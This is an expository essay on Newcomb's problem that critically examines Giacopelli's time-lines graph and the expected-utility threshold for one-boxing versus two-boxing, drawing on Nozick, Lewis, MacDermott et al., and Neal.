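# Newcomb's Problem as a Graph of Possible Histories, and Whether Expected Utility Alone Settles It

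## Newcomb's problem and the two arguments about it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how someone should choose when the outcome is uncertain. A player takes one or both of two boxes. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put a large sum in one of the boxes only if it expected the player to leave the other. Two short arguments that each look sound recommend opposite choices, and philosophers have disagreed about them for more than fifty years.

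William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". After an earlier column on the problem drew many letters, the columnist Martin Gardner returned to it in Scientific American in 1974 with *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Most of that second column is Nozick's reply to the letters.

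Many others have since attempted a solution. In *Studying Topology of Time Lines Graph leads to an alternative approach*, Giacopelli (2019), a mathematician at the University of Palermo, draws the game as a graph of events and argues that expected utility, one of the two principles Nozick's title refers to, is enough to deal with every case.

### The story and its payoffs

In Nozick's version, the predictor is a Being, and the player has enormous confidence in its forecasts. It has already correctly forecast many of the player's choices, and many choices by other people who faced the same boxes. How it does this matters little to Nozick. The Being could be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to test a theory of terrestrial psychology, or it could be God.

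The first box holds 1,000 dollars. The second holds either a million dollars or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the second. If the Being predicts that the player will take both, it leaves the second box empty. If it predicts that the player will take only the second, it puts the million in. The Being also leaves the second box empty if it expects the player to decide by a random event, such as a coin toss. The player knows all these rules, the Being knows that the player knows them, and so on. The player chooses after the Being has made its prediction and either filled the second box or left it empty.

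Most people now tell the story with a transparent first box, so the player can see the smaller sum. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) points out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's version. The player still knew what the first box held, so the change doesn't affect the structure of the problem. Taking only the opaque box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing.

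Giacopelli counts in euros and puts 10,000 in the visible box where the usual story has 1,000 dollars. (One sentence of his paper has 1,000, but his payoff table and his calculations have 10,000.) With his figures the player's payoffs are:

| | Opaque box empty | Opaque box full |
|---|---|---|
| Two-boxing | 10,000 | 1,010,000 |
| One-boxing | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Each cell of the table is the end of one history, a complete course of events made up of what the opaque box contains and what the player does. There are four:

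- The box is full and the player takes one box: 1,000,000. The forecast was right.
- The box is full and the player takes two: 1,010,000. The forecast was wrong.
- The box is empty and the player takes one: 0. The forecast was wrong.
- The box is empty and the player takes two: 10,000. The forecast was right.

If the predictor could never be wrong, only the first and last histories could happen. Nozick assumes only that the predictor is almost certain to be right, so all four are possible, but the second and third are very unlikely.

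### Expected utility, states and dominance

A utility is a number that represents how much someone wants an outcome. For simplicity, each euro counts as one unit of utility, however many the player already has. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability.

A driver can pay 4 euros for parking or risk a fine of 30 euros on a street where a warden turns up one time in ten. Not paying costs an average of 3 euros (0.1 × 30), so a driver who cares only about money and maximises expected utility does not pay.

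A state is one way things might be, and the chooser compares the options in each state. The driver's states are "a warden comes" and "no warden comes". Paying is better in the first and worse in the second, so the driver needs the probabilities. If one option does better than the other in every state, it dominates, and the principle of dominance is to choose it. The principle is attractive because the chooser can ignore the probabilities.

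Dominance reasoning can also go badly wrong. Suppose a man at the kerb offers to watch a driver's car for 5 euros, and the driver considers two states, "someone breaks a window" and "nobody breaks a window". Refusing saves 5 euros in either state, so refusing dominates. But the man may break the windows of drivers who refuse. If so, the driver's choice affects which state occurs, and the argument for refusing fails. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are suitably independent of the choice.

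Independence can mean two things. A state is causally independent of the choice if the choice has no effect on it. It is probabilistically independent if the choice is no evidence about it, so that the probability of the state is the same given either act:

P(state | act A) = P(state | act B).

The example of the man at the kerb violates both kinds of independence, as most everyday examples do. In his reply in Gardner's column, Nozick gives a case that violates only probabilistic independence. Someone knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and whoever inherits the gene for it also inherits a tendency toward scholarship. T had neither the gene nor the tendency. The son must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he prefers the scholar's life, though not enormously. Probabilistic independence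 fails because choosing graduate school would be evidence that S is his father and that he will fall ill. Causal independence holds because nothing he does now can change who his father is.

Nozick called it "perfectly wild" for the son to take up baseball to avoid the disease. He concluded that a merely probabilistic link between act and state is not enough to make someone give up dominance; the act has to influence the state. But he cautioned that the son's clear case does not settle Newcomb's less clear one just because they share a structure, since whatever makes Newcomb's case harder might also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who uses the example against one-boxers needs to explain why Newcomb's case seems less clear.

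### The two arguments

The argument for one-boxing rests on expected utility:

1. The predictor forecasts nearly every choice correctly.
2. So the opaque box is almost certainly full if the player one-boxes and almost certainly empty if the player two-boxes.
3. The player should take the option with the higher expected utility, where the weight on each payoff is its probability given that option.
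4. One-boxing has the higher expected utility, so the player should take one box.

Schmidtz and Wright suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. With 10,000 in the visible box, one-boxing is then worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 1,010,000 = 110,000. One-boxing still comes out ahead with a much less accurate predictor. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out that, with Nozick's dollar amounts, one-boxing has the higher expected value once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005.

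The argument for two-boxing rests on dominance:

1. By the time the player chooses, the million is in the opaque box or it isn't, and the choice cannot change which.
2. If the box is full, two-boxing brings 1,010,000 and one-boxing 1,000,000.
3. If the box is empty, two-boxing brings 10,000 and one-boxing nothing.
4. When one option does better in every state, and the choice has no effect on which state holds, the player should take that option. So the player should take both boxes.

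Many of the letter writers took this second argument for an attempt to outwit the predictor, and objected that the predictor would have foreseen it. Nozick thought they had oversimplified. A convinced two-boxer agrees that the predictor has almost certainly foreseen the choice, expects to get only the smaller sum, and still holds that taking both boxes is best. Some of the two-boxers who wrote in lamented that rational people would do worse in this game than irrational ones, but they did not change their minds.

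Few two-boxers tried to explain where one-boxers go wrong, but the economist William Bamberger did. He objected that one-boxers compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when what matters is the alternative payoffs open to a single individual. Nozick answered that this restates the problem, because we must still decide which probabilities the individual should use. Premise 3 of the one-box argument uses probabilities that differ from act to act, and a two-boxer counts such differences only when they reflect the act's influence on the state.

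The choice of states matters too. The two-box argument sorts the histories by what is in the box. Schmidtz and Wright set beside this a second table, which sorts the same histories by whether the predictor got it right:

| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two-boxing | 10,000 | 1,010,000 |
| One-boxing | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Neither choice is better in every state, so dominance doesn't apply. And if the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, these new states are probabilistically independent of the choice, unlike the old states, "full" and "empty". Yet the players, the boxes and the money are the same as before.

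### How people divide

Nozick reported in 1969 that almost everyone he put the problem to found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly over what it was, and many thought the other half were being silly. Gardner's readers favored taking one box. Of the first 148 who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some way of cheating, and four argued that such a predictor cannot exist. These readers chose to write to a magazine about the puzzle, so their answers are a poor guide to general opinion.

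The figures for professional philosophers are better. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports a 2020 poll of 1,785 philosophers that included the question "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Of these, 714 skipped it or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Among the remaining 1,071, 39.0 per cent accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.2 per cent accepted or leaned toward one box, and 30.8 per cent gave some other answer. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100 because a few people endorsed both.) Among those who picked a side, fewer than a quarter of specialists in decision theory favoured one box, compared with 46 per cent of non-specialists.

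The PhilPapers question gave no sums of money and no accuracy for the predictor, so respondents had to fill in the story from memory, and two people who answered differently may have had somewhat different predictors in mind. Even so, an eight-point lead with nearly a third of respondents on neither side is far from consensus.

### Drawing the game as a graph

To work out how the game unfolds in enough detail to simulate it, Giacopelli draws it as a directed graph. A directed graph consists of a set V of points, called nodes, and a set E ⊆ V × V of arrows, called edges. Each edge is an ordered pair of nodes, and the arrow runs from the first node to the second.

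His first example is someone who opens a door, switches on the lights and sits down. Each action is a node, and an arrow leads from each action to the one that follows:

(1) → (2) → (3).

This is a chain, a single line with a first node, a last node and no branches. A cycle is a route along the arrows that returns to its starting point, like a commuter's trip from home to work and back. A cycle is harmless when the nodes are places, but when they are events and an arrow means "comes before", it would make an event earlier than itself. Anyone who draws a predictor as looking into the future clearly risks creating such a cycle.

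The four possible histories can be drawn as a tree. A tree branches outward from one node, the root, and its branches never rejoin, so exactly one route leads from the root to each other node. Here the root is the start of the game. Arrows lead from it to "box full" and "box empty", and from each of these to "takes one box" and "takes both". Each of the four end points represents one history and has its own payoff.

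### The question

On Giacopelli's reading, Nozick distinguished six situations and used dominance for some and expected utility for the others. Giacopelli wants to use expected utility for all six. But the expected utility rule requires probabilities, and decision theorists have offered more than one kind. Schmidtz and Wright describe Leonard Savage's framework as giving each state one probability, whichever act the player is considering. Richard Jeffrey's framework allows a state to have a different probability for each act.

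Jeffrey's kind of expected utility gave the figures above, 900,000 for one-boxing and 110,000 for two-boxing. If the probability that the box is full is instead the same for both choices, two-boxing comes out 10,000 ahead, whatever that probability is. Both calculations are probability-weighted averages of payoffs. Does the rule "maximise expected utility" fix an answer to Newcomb's problem, or must the player settle something else first?

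## How the time-lines graph is built

Giacopelli also calculates expected utility, but complains that the calculation only analyses the results of the game and doesn't explain how the game works. He uses the graph to try to explain this. Hardly anyone has discussed the graph. As of April 2024, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Giuseppe Giacopelli*, listed the paper only as a preprint, and there seems to be no published reply. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, lists Giacopelli among mathematicians who have written on the problem, but does not discuss the graph. Readers therefore have to judge the graph from the paper's own definitions.

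### From four events to seven

Giacopelli splits the predictor's job in two. A filler puts the million in the opaque box or leaves it empty, and an oracle tells the filler what the player will choose. The obvious list of events then has four entries:

1. The filler starts the oracle.
2. The filler gets the forecast and fills the box or leaves it empty.
3. The player chooses.
4. The game has its result.

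With an arrow from each event to the next, this is a chain like the one for the door, the lights and the chair:

(1) → (2) → (3) → (4).

Giacopelli thinks the chain is too simple, because it leaves out how the forecast reaches the filler. His oracle goes from event 1 straight to event 3, in the future, and finds out what the player does there, instead of studying the player's brain or past behaviour. Then it works out its answer, which is event 5, and comes back to event 2 to deliver it. The graph therefore needs three more arrows: 1 → 3, 3 → 5 and 5 → 2.

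He argues that the forecast disturbs everything after event 2, so he adds a second future in which event 6 is the player's choice and event 7 is the result. He calls event 6 equivalent to event 3, and event 7 equivalent to event 4.

Each participant now has a time line through some of the seven events:

- Player: (1) → (2) → (3) → (4)
- Filler: (1) → (2) → (6) → (7)
- Oracle: (1) → (3) → (5) → (2) → (6) → (7)

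The player doesn't know what the filler and the oracle are doing, and waits for the filler to finish. The filler knows that the oracle will disturb the future but can't follow the oracle there, so the filler's line goes from filling the box to the second copy of the choice. The oracle meets the choice twice, once on its trip to the future and once after it has delivered the answer.

It is odd that the player's and the filler's lines separate after event 2, since neither of them travels anywhere. They could stand in the same room and watch the same hand reach for the same box, yet the graph puts the player at event 3 and the filler at event 6. The only difference Giacopelli gives between them is what they know. But knowledge can't determine which events are on someone's line, because the player's line begins with two events that the player doesn't witness.

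As it stands, the game seems to have two results, event 4 for the player and event 7 for the filler. Giacopelli recognizes this problem and addresses it by linking the copies.

### The three principles

Three principles govern the construction. The principle of time linearity holds that every participant's time line is topologically equivalent to a chain, with a first event (the "starting cause") and a last one (the "final effect"). "Topologically equivalent" means here that someone could pull the drawing straight into a single line. Giacopelli puts the principle forward as a conjecture. It rules out any line that forks or comes back to an event it has already passed, and that is why the oracle needs a second copy of the choice. Without one, the oracle's line would be

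(1) → (3) → (5) → (2) → (3) → (4),

which goes through event 3 twice.

The copy comes from the principle of retrocausation. Whenever a time line has a "singularity", the singular event splits into two or more entangled copies. Giacopelli doesn't define a singularity, but judging by the one case he treats, it is an event that a time line would otherwise pass through twice. He defines two events as entangled if they have the same outcome. Events 3 and 6 are entangled, which he writes as (3) ↔ (6), so the player does the same thing at both.

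The two results, events 4 and 7, still have to be linked. The oracle's uncorrected line meets event 4 only once, so event 4 isn't a singularity and retrocausation doesn't apply to it. Giacopelli grants that entangled choices don't guarantee entangled consequences, so he adds the principle of entanglement transmission, under which the consequences of entangled events are also entangled. This gives (4) ↔ (7), and the player and the filler then agree about how much money the player gets.

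### The cycle

All three time lines are chains, as the first principle requires. But Giacopelli defines the time-lines graph as the graph of all of them together, and when we merge them we get eight arrows. One of them, 2 → 3, comes from the player's line. Two others, 3 → 5 and 5 → 2, come from the oracle's. Together they make a cycle:

(2) → (3) → (5) → (2).

If an arrow means "comes before", the box is filled before the choice is made, the choice is made before the oracle does its work, and the oracle does its work before the box is filled. These three arrows form a loop, so no ordering of the seven events makes every arrow point forward.

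Giacopelli notes that the whole graph isn't a chain, but considers it enough that each participant's line is one. A graph doesn't have to be a chain to order events consistently. A family tree isn't a chain, yet every parent in it still comes before every child. A cycle is a worse problem because it makes a consistent order impossible, and combining chains can easily create one. If one witness heard the shot before the scream and another heard the scream before the shot, each account is consistent, but no single order of events fits both.

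One solution is to accept that the order really differs from one participant to another. Giacopelli takes this view and concludes that an oracle can disturb causality. The view is consistent, but if there is no common order, the merged graph is three separate lists drawn together, and we can't learn how the game unfolds from its overall shape.

The second copy of the choice removes the loop from the oracle's line, but the player's line still runs from 2 to 3. A smaller repair is to send the player through the second copy as well, which gives the player the same line as the filler. Event 4 then drops out, and six arrows remain: 1 → 2, 2 → 6, 6 → 7, 1 → 3, 3 → 5 and 5 → 2. They contain no cycle, and the only order that fits them all is 1, 3, 5, 2, 6, 7. This order is the oracle's line, and Giacopelli's program follows it.

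In the repaired graph, though, event 3 is more like a preview of a choice than a choice the player lives through. *Saving Time* (2021), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a similar idea from the same discomfort, which is that in Newcomb's problem we want to think of the decision as coming before the boxes are filled, although physically it comes after. The essay considers having several systems of "before" and "after", but says this probably wouldn't remove every loop. It presents as more promising the idea that an abstract model of the action comes before the boxes are filled, while the action itself comes later. In Giacopelli's graph, event 3 would be the model and event 6 the action.

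The essay also raises the problem of what stops us from swapping the two nodes in such a pair, since they always agree. Giacopelli's sign ↔ has no direction, so the outcomes of events 3 and 6 can't show which of the two is the preview.

### Two meanings of an arrow

Giacopelli draws an arrow wherever there is what he calls a relation of temporal causality. This conflates temporal order with causal influence. Opening the door comes before sitting down but doesn't cause it. Similarly, the box is filled before the player chooses, but the player can't see inside, so the contents don't affect the choice. The arrow 2 → 3 therefore represents only temporal order, while 3 → 5 represents influence, since the oracle bases its answer on what it finds at event 3.

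Either meaning alone gives a graph without a cycle. If arrows show only what influences what, then 2 → 3 disappears. The choice influences the forecast, the forecast influences the contents, and the contents and the choice together fix the result. If arrows show only the order on the clock in the room, the outcome depends on how the forecaster works. Hoang describes a predictor that uses a large body of data to estimate the probability that the player will take one box, then tosses a coin with that bias to decide whether to fill the box. All of this happens before the player chooses, so the events form an ordinary chain:

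(1) → (5) → (2) → (3) → (4).

A forecaster of this kind needs no copies and no principle of retrocausation. Giacopelli needs both only because the oracle literally visits the choice. Nozick left the Being's method open, so his story doesn't require such a visit.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows the benefit of giving a graph's arrows a single fixed meaning. It draws Newcomb's problem as a Bayes net, a directed graph without cycles whose arrows show how the joint probability of several variables splits into conditional probabilities. The net has three nodes, for the player's decision, the prediction and the payoff. Arrows go from the decision to the prediction, and from both of these to the payoff. The arrow from the decision to the prediction records only that the two are associated. It looks as though it runs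 backwards in time, but the paper states that it isn't causal. To draw the problem with causal arrows alone, the paper adds a fourth node for the player's predisposition, which influences both the decision and the prediction.

### Must the two choices agree?

Giacopelli argues that events 3 and 6 must have the same outcome because they have the same causes. On this account, they are the same event with and without the oracle's contribution, and the oracle influences neither because the player chooses without knowing what the filler has done.

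If the box is opaque and the player doesn't know what is in it, we can usually assume that the contents don't influence the player's choice. But the person who fills the box might sound more excited after putting in a million, and the player might respond to this without noticing. The story has to rule out such cues.

The last step needs more. Two events with the same causes must have the same outcome only if the causes settle the outcome completely. Suppose a player's choice is partly a matter of chance, with a 90 per cent probability of one-boxing at each event, independently. The two choices then agree with probability

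0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

so in 18 games out of 100 the oracle would visit one choice and the player would go on to make the other.

If 3 and 6 were one event that the oracle meets twice, they would agree trivially. But they should then be one node, and the oracle's line would again pass through it twice, which time linearity forbids. Giacopelli therefore needs two events, and to make them match he must either assume that its causes fully determine the choice or simply stipulate that the copies match. A model can include such a stipulation, but he presents the match as a consequence of the player's ignorance, which isn't enough to guarantee it.

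The tie links the choice to a copy of that choice, but not to the forecast. An oracle could visit event 3, see the player take one box, and still report at event 5 that the player will take two. Events 3 and 6 would still match. Giacopelli's formula and program use two accuracy rates to account for how often the forecast is right.

### If the boxes are transparent

If the second box is made of glass, the player sees whether the million is there before choosing, and Giacopelli's reason for the tie no longer applies. It also becomes unclear what event 3 is, because the filler has already acted by then on the player's line but not on the oracle's. This makes no difference to the player when the box is opaque, but when it is glass we have to say what the player sees.

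We can still ask whether the tie could hold. Let the oracle be perfectly accurate, and let the player have a rule for what to do on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one. Write *x* for the choice that the oracle finds at event 3, *g*(*x*) for the contents that the filler then provides, and *f* for the player's rule. At event 6 the player chooses *f*(*g*(*x*)), so the tie requires

*x* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

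There are four possible rules:

| Player's rule | Choices that satisfy the tie |
|---|---|
| One box whatever the player sees | One box |
| Both boxes whatever the player sees | Both boxes |
| One box if full, both if empty | Either |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | None |

A player with the third rule has two consistent histories, one ending with 1,000,000 and the other with 10,000, and the graph doesn't determine which one occurs. A player with the fourth rule has no consistent history, because the player's choice always contradicts what the oracle finds. If the oracle finds that the player takes one box, the filler fills the box, and the player sees the million and takes both. If the oracle finds that the player takes both, the filler leaves the box empty, and the player takes one.

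MacDermott and colleagues discuss this contrary player and point out that a slightly less reliable predictor doesn't help. Someone who takes one box only when the million is absent makes the forecast wrong every time, so the story can't include both this player and a predictor that is right in 99 per cent of cases. A Bayes net can't represent the story either. It would need one arrow from the decision to the prediction and another from the prediction, which the player now sees, back to the decision, and a Bayes net can't contain a cycle. The problem with glass boxes is therefore not specific to Giacopelli's way of drawing the graph.

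One known repair, which MacDermott and colleagues attribute to C. J. G. Meacham, bans players with contrary rules. The other, which they adopt, changes what the predictor forecasts, so that it fills the box if and only if it expects the player to take one box on seeing that the box is full. More generally, they propose that an accurate forecast should depend on the player's rule for deciding, not on the decision itself.

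With this change, every rule in the table leads to exactly one history. With Giacopelli's payoffs, players with the first and third rules find the box full and get 1,000,000. A player with the second rule finds it empty and gets 10,000. The contrary player finds it empty, takes only that box and gets nothing. The predictor is right about the contrary player, who would have taken both boxes if the million had been there.

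With this repair, Giacopelli's graph would no longer tie what the player does to what the oracle finds. The oracle would find "both boxes" at event 3, and the contrary player would take one box at event 6.

Giacopelli's game avoids all this because his player never learns what the filler did. But that ignorance is a rule of the game, not part of the principle of retrocausation. The principle requires the copies of any singular event to be entangled, whatever the participants can see, and a contrary player makes that impossible.

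### Must the two results agree?

The result of the game depends on both the choice and the contents of the box. Two players can both take one box and end up a million dollars apart, because one player's box was full and the other's was empty. So the link between the choices guarantees a link between the results only if the contents are also the same on both time lines.

The player's line and the filler's line both go through event 2. If that is a single event with a single outcome, the box has the same contents in both futures, and (4) ↔ (7) follows from the tie between the choices and the rules of the game, without a principle of transmission. But Giacopelli introduces the second future because the forecast has disturbed the future of event 2, and he describes the two choices as the same event with and without the oracle. If the first future is what would happen without the oracle, the filler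 has no forecast there, and nothing determines what goes in the box. The filler might leave it empty in the first future and fill it in the second. A player who takes one box in both would then get nothing at event 4 and 1,000,000 at event 7. Giacopelli has to stipulate that the contents are the same to rule this out.

Entanglement transmission is also too broad as a general principle. Event 3 has arrows to the result at 4 and the oracle's work at 5, while event 6 has an arrow only to the result at 7. Taken literally, the principle means that every consequence of event 3 shares its outcome with every consequence of event 6, so the oracle's forecast would have the same outcome as the payoff, which is a sum of money. Giacopelli surely means only matching consequences, but then someone has to say which consequences match and whether their other causes match too.

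### One choice, drawn twice

Two arrows leave event 2, one to event 3 and one to event 6. Giacopelli draws the original time line as a solid line and what he calls the alternative time line as a dashed one. Both branches contain the player's choice, so the fork does not represent the player's two options. The tie makes the choice the same on both branches. If the player takes one box at event 3, the player also takes one box at event 6, and the two branches end with the same payoff.

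A decision tree has a separate branch for each option, so that someone can compare what lies at the ends. The time-lines graph has one unspecified choice and a duplicate of it. To get the four histories back, we have to fill in the events by hand:

| Choice (3 and 6) | Forecast (5) | Opaque box (2) | Result (4 and 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Full | 1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | Empty | 0 |
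| Both boxes | Both boxes | Empty | 10,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | Full | 1,010,000 |

The arrows are the same in every row. The graph's shape doesn't distinguish a player who takes one box from a player who takes two, so it can't favour either.

This isn't a flaw in every use of such a graph. The Bayes net that MacDermott and colleagues draw has no separate branches for the options either. Its decision node is a variable that can have the value "one box" or "both boxes", and the net includes a probability for each value of a variable given the values of the variables that point to it. We could treat Giacopelli's events as variables too, but we would still need a source other than the arrows for the payoffs and probabilities.

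A program can also show all the options without a graph. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem with 1 dollar in the first box and 10 dollars or nothing in the second. Its program draws the choice and the prediction separately, with equal odds for each option, so each of the four possible pairs has a probability of 1/4. The instruction "OBSERVE(prediction = choice)" then discards the two pairs that don't match. In the remaining pairs, a player who takes both boxes gets 1 dollar and a player who takes only the second gets 10.

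That program links the forecast directly to the choice, without an oracle's journey or a second copy of the choice, in a single line that anyone can inspect and dispute. It treats one-boxing and two-boxing as separate cases with their own payoffs. The line as written works only for a predictor that is never wrong. If the predictor can be wrong, all four rows of Giacopelli's game remain possible, and ranking the two choices requires a probability for each row given the choice.

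## The expected-utility formula and the program that simulates the graph

Giacopelli calculates the player's expected utility before drawing any graph, using only the payoff table and two accuracy rates. The first, p1, is the probability that the forecast is right given two-boxing. A correct forecast of two-boxing leaves the opaque box empty, so p1 is also the probability that a two-boxer finds it empty. The second, p2, is the probability that the forecast is right given one-boxing, which is also the probability that a one-boxer finds the million.

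A two-boxer therefore gets 10,000 with probability p1 and 1,010,000 with probability 1 − p1:

U(two-boxing) = 10,000 p1 + 1,010,000 (1 − p1) = 1,010,000 − 1,000,000 p1.

A one-boxer gets 1,000,000 with probability p2 and otherwise nothing:

U(one-boxing) = 1,000,000 p2.

Two-boxing is worth at least as much as one-boxing when 1,010,000 − 1,000,000 p1 ≥ 1,000,000 p2. Dividing by a million and rearranging gives

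p1 + p2 ≤ 1.01.

The extra 0.01 is the 10,000 that a one-boxer gives up, expressed as a fraction of the million. A two-boxer finds the million with probability 1 − p1 and a one-boxer finds it with probability p2, so one-boxing has the higher expected utility when p2 exceeds 1 − p1 by more than 0.01.

The same steps work for any two prizes. Call the small prize s, the large one L, and their ratio r = s/L. Two-boxing is then worth L + s − L p1, one-boxing is worth L p2, and two-boxing does at least as well when

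p1 + p2 ≤ 1 + r.

With Nozick's dollar amounts, r is 0.001, so one-boxing has the higher expected utility if the two rates add up to more than 1.001. If the two prizes are equal, r is 1 and the threshold is 2, which a perfect predictor reaches but cannot exceed.

Forty years before Giacopelli, David Lewis gave the same threshold in a slightly different form in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He showed that one-boxing has the higher expected value when the average of the two rates, as the player estimates them, exceeds (1 + r)/2. This threshold is 0.5005 for Nozick's amounts, as Gardner's readers had found, and 0.505 for Giacopelli's. Lewis wanted to show that the problem does not require a nearly infallible predictor. Two prisoners who are only a little alike can predict each other well enough to exceed the threshold.

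People may not be inclined to take one box at such low accuracies. Nozick presumed that if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time, everyone would take both boxes, although by the formula one-boxing is then worth 600,000 and two-boxing 410,000. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026), a statistician at the University of Toronto, disagrees with Nozick and thinks many people would take one box at 60 per cent, though he would take both himself.

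These thresholds assume that each extra euro is worth as much as the last. Giacopelli's general inequality allows any four positive payoffs, so we can also use utilities that grow more slowly than the money. Suppose a player's utility is the square root of the winnings. The four payoffs of 0, 10,000, 1,000,000 and 1,010,000 euros then have utilities of 0, 100, 1,000 and about 1,005. For a predictor that is equally accurate about both choices, the threshold rises only slightly, from 0.505 to about 0.528, because the 10,000 euros matter more to such a player.

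### The plane of accuracy rates

Giacopelli plots the pairs of accuracy rates as points in a square. If p1 runs along the bottom from 0 to 1 and p2 runs up the side, the threshold is a straight line from (0.01, 1), near the top left corner, to (1, 0.01), near the bottom right. Two-boxing has the higher expected utility below the line, which he colours red, and one-boxing has the higher expected utility above it, which he colours blue.

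He marks two points, the perfect predictor at (1, 1) and the random one at (0.5, 0.5). A few others help to show how the square works:

| Predictor | p1 | p2 | Two-boxing | One-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Right 90% of the time about either choice | 0.9 | 0.9 | 110,000 | 900,000 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 510,000 | 500,000 |
| Always forecasts one box | 0 | 1 | 1,010,000 | 1,000,000 |
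| Always forecasts both boxes | 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0 | 1,010,000 | 0 |

The expected utility of two-boxing minus that of one-boxing is 1,010,000 − 1,000,000 (p1 + p2), so the difference depends only on the sum of the two rates. It is the same for all predictors on any given line parallel to the threshold.

On one of these parallel lines, p1 + p2 = 1, the probability of a full box is the same for a two-boxer (1 − p1) as for a one-boxer (p2), so the choice and the contents are probabilistically independent. If q is this probability, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000 q + 10,000, so two-boxing gains exactly 10,000 everywhere on the line. The coin-tosser is in the middle of the line, and the predictors that always forecast one-boxing and always forecast two-boxing are at its ends.

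A narrow strip lies between the independence line and the threshold, where the forecast carries some information but too little to make up for losing 10,000 euros. A predictor that is right 50.2 per cent of the time about either choice falls in this strip. A one-boxer is slightly more likely than a two-boxer to find the million (0.502 against 0.498), but two-boxing is worth 508,000 and one-boxing 502,000. Giacopelli reduces Nozick's six situations to two cases, according to whether the filler's response depends on the player's choice. His own formula divides them slightly differently, because in the strip the response depends on the choice and two-boxing is still worth more.

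Giacopelli thinks the square accounts for both classical answers, because the random predictor is in the red area and the perfect one in the blue. But the two sides already agree about the red area. Lewis notes that when the predictor falls below the threshold, every conception of rationality recommends taking both boxes. They disagree about the blue area, where Lewis would still take both boxes however reliable the predictor was, while the formula recommends one-boxing at every point.

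### Why a single accuracy figure isn't enough

People often describe the predictor's accuracy with one number, such as being right 90 per cent of the time. In a 1975 paper, the philosopher Isaac Levi objected that this can leave the problem unsolved. Neal explains in a footnote that if one-boxers greatly outnumber two-boxers, or the reverse, the predictor can be right about nearly everyone but often wrong about the smaller group.

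If 900 of 1,000 players take both boxes and 100 take one, a predictor that is right about 90 per cent of each group gets 810 two-boxers and 90 one-boxers right. A second predictor that forecasts "both boxes" every time, without examining any players, gets all 900 two-boxers right and all 100 one-boxers wrong. Both predictors make 900 correct forecasts out of 1,000.

With the first predictor, one-boxing is worth 900,000 and two-boxing 110,000. With the second, the opaque box is always empty, so one-boxing is worth nothing and two-boxing 10,000. An overall accuracy of 90 per cent is therefore compatible with opposite recommendations. In symbols, the overall accuracy is

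P(right) = p1 × P(two-boxing) + p2 × P(one-boxing),

and someone who knows only the left-hand side can't recover p1 + p2 from it.

Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution as stated. Neal finds it more natural to read the story as fixing a separate accuracy for each choice, since this measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each way. That seems the right reading of Nozick, and Giacopelli avoids the difficulty by using two rates from the start. Using two rates means that a predictor's record has to list one-boxers and two-boxers separately.

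Neal's example shows how easily a predictor's accuracy can differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. The predictor sorts people into two groups. The first group makes up 80 per cent of the population, and 5 per cent of its members would take one box. The second makes up the other 20 per cent, and 55 per cent of its members would take one box. The obvious method is to forecast each group's majority choice, which is two boxes for the first group and one box for the second. This is correct for 89.4 per cent of two-boxers but only 73.3 per cent of one-boxers.

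To make the two rates equal, Neal has the predictor randomise. It still forecasts "one box" for everyone in the second group, but now also for a random 13.9 per cent of the first. Both rates are then 77 per cent, the highest equal accuracy these two groups allow. In the same population, a predictor that always forecast "both boxes" would be right for the 85 per cent of people who take both. Its overall accuracy would be higher, but its forecasts would not help anyone work out which choice goes with the million.

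The direction of the conditional probability also matters. When Neal's majority-rule predictor forecasts one-boxing, it is right 55 per cent of the time, because 55 per cent of the second group are one-boxers. But p2 is 0.733, the share of one-boxers for whom the predictor forecasts one-boxing. A player comparing the two choices needs p2, and would underestimate the value of one-boxing by about 183,000 euros by using 0.55 instead.

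Neal recounts a version of the game with separate rates that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran in 1992. They told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choices from their answers to earlier questions. One box held 20 points and the other held perhaps 250. They also told participants that, so far, 92 per cent of those who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, against 17 per cent of those who took both. That makes p2 0.92 and p1 0.83, for a sum of 1.75. With these prizes r is 0.08, so the sum exceeds the threshold of 1.08, and one-boxing has an expected score of 230 points, against 62.5 for two-boxing. Of the participants, 65 per cent took one box.

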